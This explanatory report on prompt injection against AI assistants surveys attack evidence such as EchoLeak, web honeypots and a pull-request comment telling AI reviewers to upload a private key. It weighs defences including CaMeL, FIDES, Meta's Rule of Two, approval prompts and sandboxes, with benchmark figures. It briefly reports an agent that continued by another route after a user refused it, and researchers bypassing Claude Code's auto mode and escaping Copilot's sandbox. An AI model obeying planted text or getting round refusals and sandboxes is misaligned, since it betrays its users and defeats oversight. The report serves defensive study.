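| "Summarize with AI" prompts | Yes, 50 prompts | No figures | In a demonstration | None shown |
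| Tools on criminal forums | Advertised for sale | Not observed | Not established | None shown |
| EchoLeak | By researchers | In researchers' tests | In researchers' tests | None, according to Microsoft |

None of these cases connects text planted by a stranger to a real user's loss. In the web cases, strangers planted the text, but no outside observer has seen a user's assistant act on it. In EchoLeak, researchers planted the text that the assistant obeyed. The Freysa agent lost real money, but the winner typed the instructions in directly.

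There may still be a few victims. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) said in May that only a handful of victims had been confirmed. Darktrace sells email protection and has no reason to understate the threat, so its statement is decent evidence that publicly confirmed victims were rare at the time.

Some site owners may know more about the second and third levels than researchers do. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections that work as honeypots, or traps that make an obedient agent reveal itself. One tells the agent to request a certain page and include its model's name and the answer to a sum. The site's owner has a record of every agent that complied, but the archive contains only the injection, not the agents' requests.

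### Too low or too high?

The counts of planted text leave out most of the places where an attack would do damage. Common Crawl has no private mailboxes, calendars or company files, and little social media. A site can also show an injection only to AI agents and send an ordinary page to the archive's crawler. Khodayari and colleagues say their search could also miss injections in images, disguised text or languages other than English, and present their total as a lower bound.

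The search phrases also affect what the scans seem to show about attackers. In the web measurement, 99% of injections openly tried to override the model's task, but the researchers had found them largely by searching for phrases that do this. Google found little sophistication, but it had searched in a similar way. Neither search would reliably find the businesslike messages that OpenAI considers most effective, or poisoned documents, which contain no distinctive phrase to search for.

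Successful attacks are also the least likely to become public. A victim who sees no sign of the attack, as in EchoLeak, cannot report it. The logs that might show what happened belong to the assistant's maker or its customers, who seldom publish them.

However, 15,387 is too high as a count of attacks. It includes pranks, experiments, protests by site owners and employers' attempts to catch automated job applications. It also counts every copy of an injection, including 1,262 with the same wording from one site. A count of raw matches would overstate attacks even more, since more than half of the matches in Common Crawl turned out to be harmless.

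These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different kinds of text. The number of open instructions to machines on the public web is fairly well established, and most are not attempts to steal. The number of injections written to steal from a particular company could be far above 13, because they are most likely to be in employees' inboxes, which none of these web scans covered.

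## Can an assistant be built so that a fooled model does little harm?

Even if a model sometimes obeys a stranger's text, its developer can limit what the model can do after reading it. David C recommends the strictest version of this limit, in which a model that processes a party's text keeps only that party's privileges. An email assistant that followed this rule would lose most of the features people want from it.

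In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an email and calendar assistant that handles requests like the second, third and fourth in this table.

| Request | What happens under the rule |
|---|---|
| Summarise this stranger's email | Works, because the stranger could have written the summary |
| What is the status of Project A? | Fails if the search finds an outsider's email, since outsiders may not read the rest of the mailbox |
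| Reply with the information the sender wants, using my recent mail | Fails, because the sender may not search the mailbox |
| Tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week | Works if software can find the collaborators without showing the model an outsider's text |
| Move the newsletters to a folder | Fails, because a newsletter's publisher may not move the user's mail |

In return for these losses, the user gets a firm guarantee that the model can't take certain actions. It can't send mail, for example, if the software around it blocks sending. Microsoft calls withholding a tool a deterministic defence, whereas training, marking and filtering are only probabilistic. However, the guarantee covers only the blocked action, and a model without a mail tool can still give its user a false summary.

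The rule applies to each model separately, and a product can use more than one. Several designs therefore have one model read the outside text while another model, or ordinary software, decides what to do.

### The rule of two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a looser restriction until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Under it, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. Willison's lethal trifecta concerns data theft, while Meta's third property also covers harm such as deleting mail.

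Meta applies the rule to an imaginary Email-Bot, which reads the inbox and sends replies.

| What Email-Bot gives up | How it would then work | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with everyone else's mail |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Almost everything |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | Unattended replies to new contacts |

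Users lose the least when the assistant gives up free communication. Trusting known senders is also less safe than it sounds, because a friend can forward a stranger's text. Måløy's attack on Copilot in Word reached its second victim in a report that a colleague had written.

An assistant can satisfy the rule and still cause harm. Bunq's assistant showed the customer a phishing message. If it could only read the account and answer questions, it had just two of the three properties and so satisfied the rule. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover less serious results of injection, such as misinformation in an answer, and that a user may approve an action without looking at it.

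### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's kind of language model. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, designed so that any untrusted text an agent reads cannot trigger a harmful action. They describe six ways to do this.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
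|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing by way of the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the content of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
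| Dual LLM | A model with tools plans the work, and a model without tools reads the outside text | Corrupt the values the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which can call the reading model | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

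Map-reduce, which gives each file to a separate model, can leave an attacker with little to gain. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model read all the files, a planted instruction could make it send other documents to the attacker. If each model reads one file and answers only whether it is an invoice, a planted instruction can at most get its own file accepted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by writing a fake invoice.

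Planning in advance protects less. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A planted calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can completely rewrite the email.

### One request through CaMeL

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the split between a planning model and a reading model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich later found a gap in this design and built CaMeL to close it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains their work with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

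Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to give a false address for Bob. CaMeL first turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, roughly like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's address?", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
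```

The request then goes through five steps.

1. The planning model writes the program from the user's request alone. It never sees the notes, so nothing in them can add a line.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and gives them a label. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the system, explains that a label records where a value came from and who may read it.
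3. The reading model, which has no tools, looks for Bob's address in the notes and returns the attacker's. If the notes also contained an order to delete files, the order would have no effect, because the interpreter treats whatever this model returns as a value.
4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that traces it to the notes. It then fetches the document, which has a label of its own.
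5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks its policy, which allows mail only to trusted recipients. The address came from an untrusted source and isn't one the user has approved, so the interpreter stops and asks the user.

The original dual-LLM design had no labels, so it lacked the fifth step and would have sent the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the reading model copies private notes into a reply that the plan then sends.

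The attacker could instead change the document's title, so that the real Bob receives the wrong file. A policy that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the file would block a salary list that Bob isn't permitted to see, but it would let through any wrong file that he is.

### Labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that also labels data but plans one step at a time. Each label has two parts. One marks the data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists the people who may read it. When the model produces something from two pieces of data $x$ and $y$, the software combines their labels in the most cautious way:

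$$\ell_{xy}=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y$$

Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For readers, the combination keeps only the people on both lists:

$$\{A,B,C\}\sqcup\{B,C,D\}=\{B,C\}$$

If Ana, Bob and Carol may read one report, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both.

Before a tool runs, the software checks labels against two rules. The first is that an action with consequences needs a trusted context and trusted inputs. The second is that data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. A developer can require one or both rules for a tool. Many messages need a looser version of the first rule, in which the decision to send and the recipient must be trusted but the text need not be.

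If these rules are applied naively, a single outside email makes the whole context untrusted and blocks every consequential action after it. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in named variables. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without adding the text to its context.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on untrusted text that is hidden from it. In one example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if any of them proposes a meeting. A reading model answers only yes or no, and the planner sees that answer. If it is yes, the reading model extracts the details into another variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. A policy can allow this because a yes or no can't carry an instruction. An attacker can still cause a false yes and choose the details of the event.

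### What the designs cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. They compared it with a basic agent and ran each agent with and without the policy checks. The middle columns give the share of tasks each agent completed when not attacked.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
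| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The checks stopped the attacks, and hiding text in variables recovered some of the usefulness lost to the checks. But FIDES with checks still completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four kinds, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger planner, OpenAI's o1, raised the share of travel tasks FIDES completed from 41% to 68%.

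The reports of zero successful attacks depend on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks, but Costa and colleagues inspected and discounted them. Across the agents, some of the cases they discounted were scoring errors. Others were actions that the policy allowed, or attacks that changed a text but not the agent's actions, though users may still care about an altered text.

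CaMeL appears to reduce task completion less on the same benchmark. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) gives its completion rate as 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended system. But CaMeL completed only 13.3% of tasks when Zhang and colleagues tested it on their disputes and similar cases. Their tasks often require weighing evidence from several sources, which is probably much harder to plan in advance than AgentDojo's tasks. The reduction evidently depends on the kind of work, so a company could not use either figure to predict its own results.

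Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons treat the protected agents unfairly. Many real agents ask a person to approve consequential actions, so an agent that completes more tasks may do so only by interrupting its user more often. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes with at most $k$ approvals per task:

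$$\mathrm{TCR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\{\,i:\ \text{the agent completes task } i \text{ and } v_i\le k\,\}\Big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $v_i$ is the number of actions in task $i$ that need approval. The table gives their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, gives the planner the policies, and the planner tries to choose steps that comply with them.

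| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic, approval only when a label check fails | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

By this measure, labels make an agent more useful because software can answer many questions that would otherwise go to the user. The result assumes that users approve the right actions and refuse the wrong ones. Without that assumption, the basic agent would also be less safe than the others.

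Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case, since a planner that can't see the screen doesn't know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that writes a program with a branch for each situation it can foresee, such as a cookie pop-up. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected, the protected version completed 31 (28%) with one attempt at each and 62 (57%) with five. The higher figure assumes that somebody can tell which attempt worked.

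CaMeL used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent in these tests, and FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called the planner again at every step. That would make FIDES expensive to run on long on-screen tasks, though the overhead could be smaller in a product that uses ordinary tools.

All these results come from benchmarks, not from products in use. In July 2025 Microsoft listed FIDES among its research projects and described simpler protections in Copilot, such as file permissions, blocked channels and requiring the user's approval before an email is sent. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide for companies published in August 2026, says that a valid credential lets an agent into a system but doesn't establish which actions the agent has authority to take there. That distinction applies to both approaches.

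### What still gets through

None of these designs can tell whether a document is true. In another example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks the assistant to summarise three emails and send the summary as a Slack message. A planted sentence could make the reading model return an empty summary, and FIDES would still send it if the policy allows untrusted text in messages. A poisoned document with no instructions would affect the summary in the same way.

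False content can also steer an agent whose plan the attacker can't rewrite. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan included a branch for closing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers had other models cross-check what the agent saw, but versions of the attack still succeeded. They had left out CaMeL's policies on data, because a policy can restrict an action such as sending mail but is hard to apply to a click at a certain point on a screen.

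A plan with branches can leak information even if every label is correct. Suppose a program sends an outsider the short agenda if the private notes mention a merger, and the long agenda if they don't. Both agendas are public, so both pass the check, but the outsider learns something about the notes by seeing which one arrives. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues explain that full protection would require blocking almost every action outsiders can see after the agent has read anything secret. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this kind of leak by also labeling whatever depends on a branch.

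Somebody also has to assign the labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, but a company has no list of the attacks it will face. Some fields are easy to label. A bank knows that it records the amount of a payment and that the payer writes the description. A report on a company's shared drive is harder. If the company trusts everything its employees write, it will trust what the dishonest saleswoman in *ConfusedPilot* writes, but the assistant can do little with the company's own files if none of them are trusted. Willison admires CaMeL but worries about leaving such policies to users, because he finds them difficult himself after two decades of work on application security.

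Tasks in which a document determines the next step are the hardest for these designs. They make up only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES deliberately blocks most of those. Yet a user may legitimately want an agent to follow instructions in a file, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* allows for this by letting a user delegate authority to a to-do list.

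Prudentia lets the user endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. This saves effort, but the endorsement also covers any hidden text in the email. Approving the actions one at a time would give the user more chances to notice a task that an attacker had added.

### Asking the user

Most of these designs leave the difficult cases to a person, so they depend on people reading what they approve. CaMeL prompts the user about an unknown address, Meta's rule requires supervision for an agent with all three properties, and Copilot in Outlook leaves the user to send the mail.

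Many users don't read permission requests carefully. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 people who use AI agents and found that only three did, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that the user's review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge the action. For instance, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do.

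In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code for individual and team customers so that a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks most actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of requests. Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic's test with commands known to be dangerous is better evidence. According to the blog Hyrax, people blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

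Anthropic produced these figures itself and published them to justify a change to its product, and not every dangerous command comes from an injection. But the decline over a session fits the smaller studies. The classifier is still a probabilistic defence that missed 116 commands, and an attacker can look for others it misses. Rehberger says he found a way past the same auto mode.

Refusing an agent's request may not be enough to enforce a limit either. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described refusing several requests, after which the agent continued in a different way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit.

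People seem to pay more attention when they judge a whole plan. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, though many of those rejections may be for reasons other than safety. CaMeL produces its plan before it reads any outside text, so a user could approve the plan first. That wouldn't expose Bob's false address, because the plan specifies only that the address will come from the notes. The assistant has to ask the user again once the address is known, and show where it came from. Kolluri and colleagues suggest building such requests from the labels, which an attacker can't alter, but leave the design of the screen to later work.

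Even an attentive person can miss a well-hidden attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a draft email can contain private data encoded in invisible characters, and that a draft is much harder to check when a voice assistant reads it aloud.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the files and servers an agent can reach, and it doesn't rely on anyone paying attention. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, compares sandboxing with other protections against a single attack. In that attack, a stranger proposes a change to a software project and includes a comment with instructions for AI reviewers to upload the developer's private key.

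| Protection | What it does against this attack |
|---|---|
| Saved copy of the project | Nothing, because restoring files doesn't bring back a stolen key |
| Permission request | Shows the upload command to a developer who reads it |
| Limits on files | Stop the agent from reading a key stored outside the project |
| Limits on the network | Stop an upload to a server that isn't on the approved list |

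Either kind of limit stops this theft even if the model is completely fooled. But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability needs its own configuration, which may be why people turn protections off. An approved server can also pass data on, as Teams did in EchoLeak and Bing did in SearchLeak. Lahav escaped from Copilot's sandbox through flaws in the software around it.

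A sandbox helps an email assistant less than it helps a coding agent, because an email assistant has to read private mail and write to other people. The nearest equivalent is a short list of people it may write to without asking the user. Such a list barely inconveniences someone who mostly writes to the same colleagues, and it keeps a fooled model from sending their mail to a stranger. It would not stop a worm like Morris II from spreading among the people on the list.
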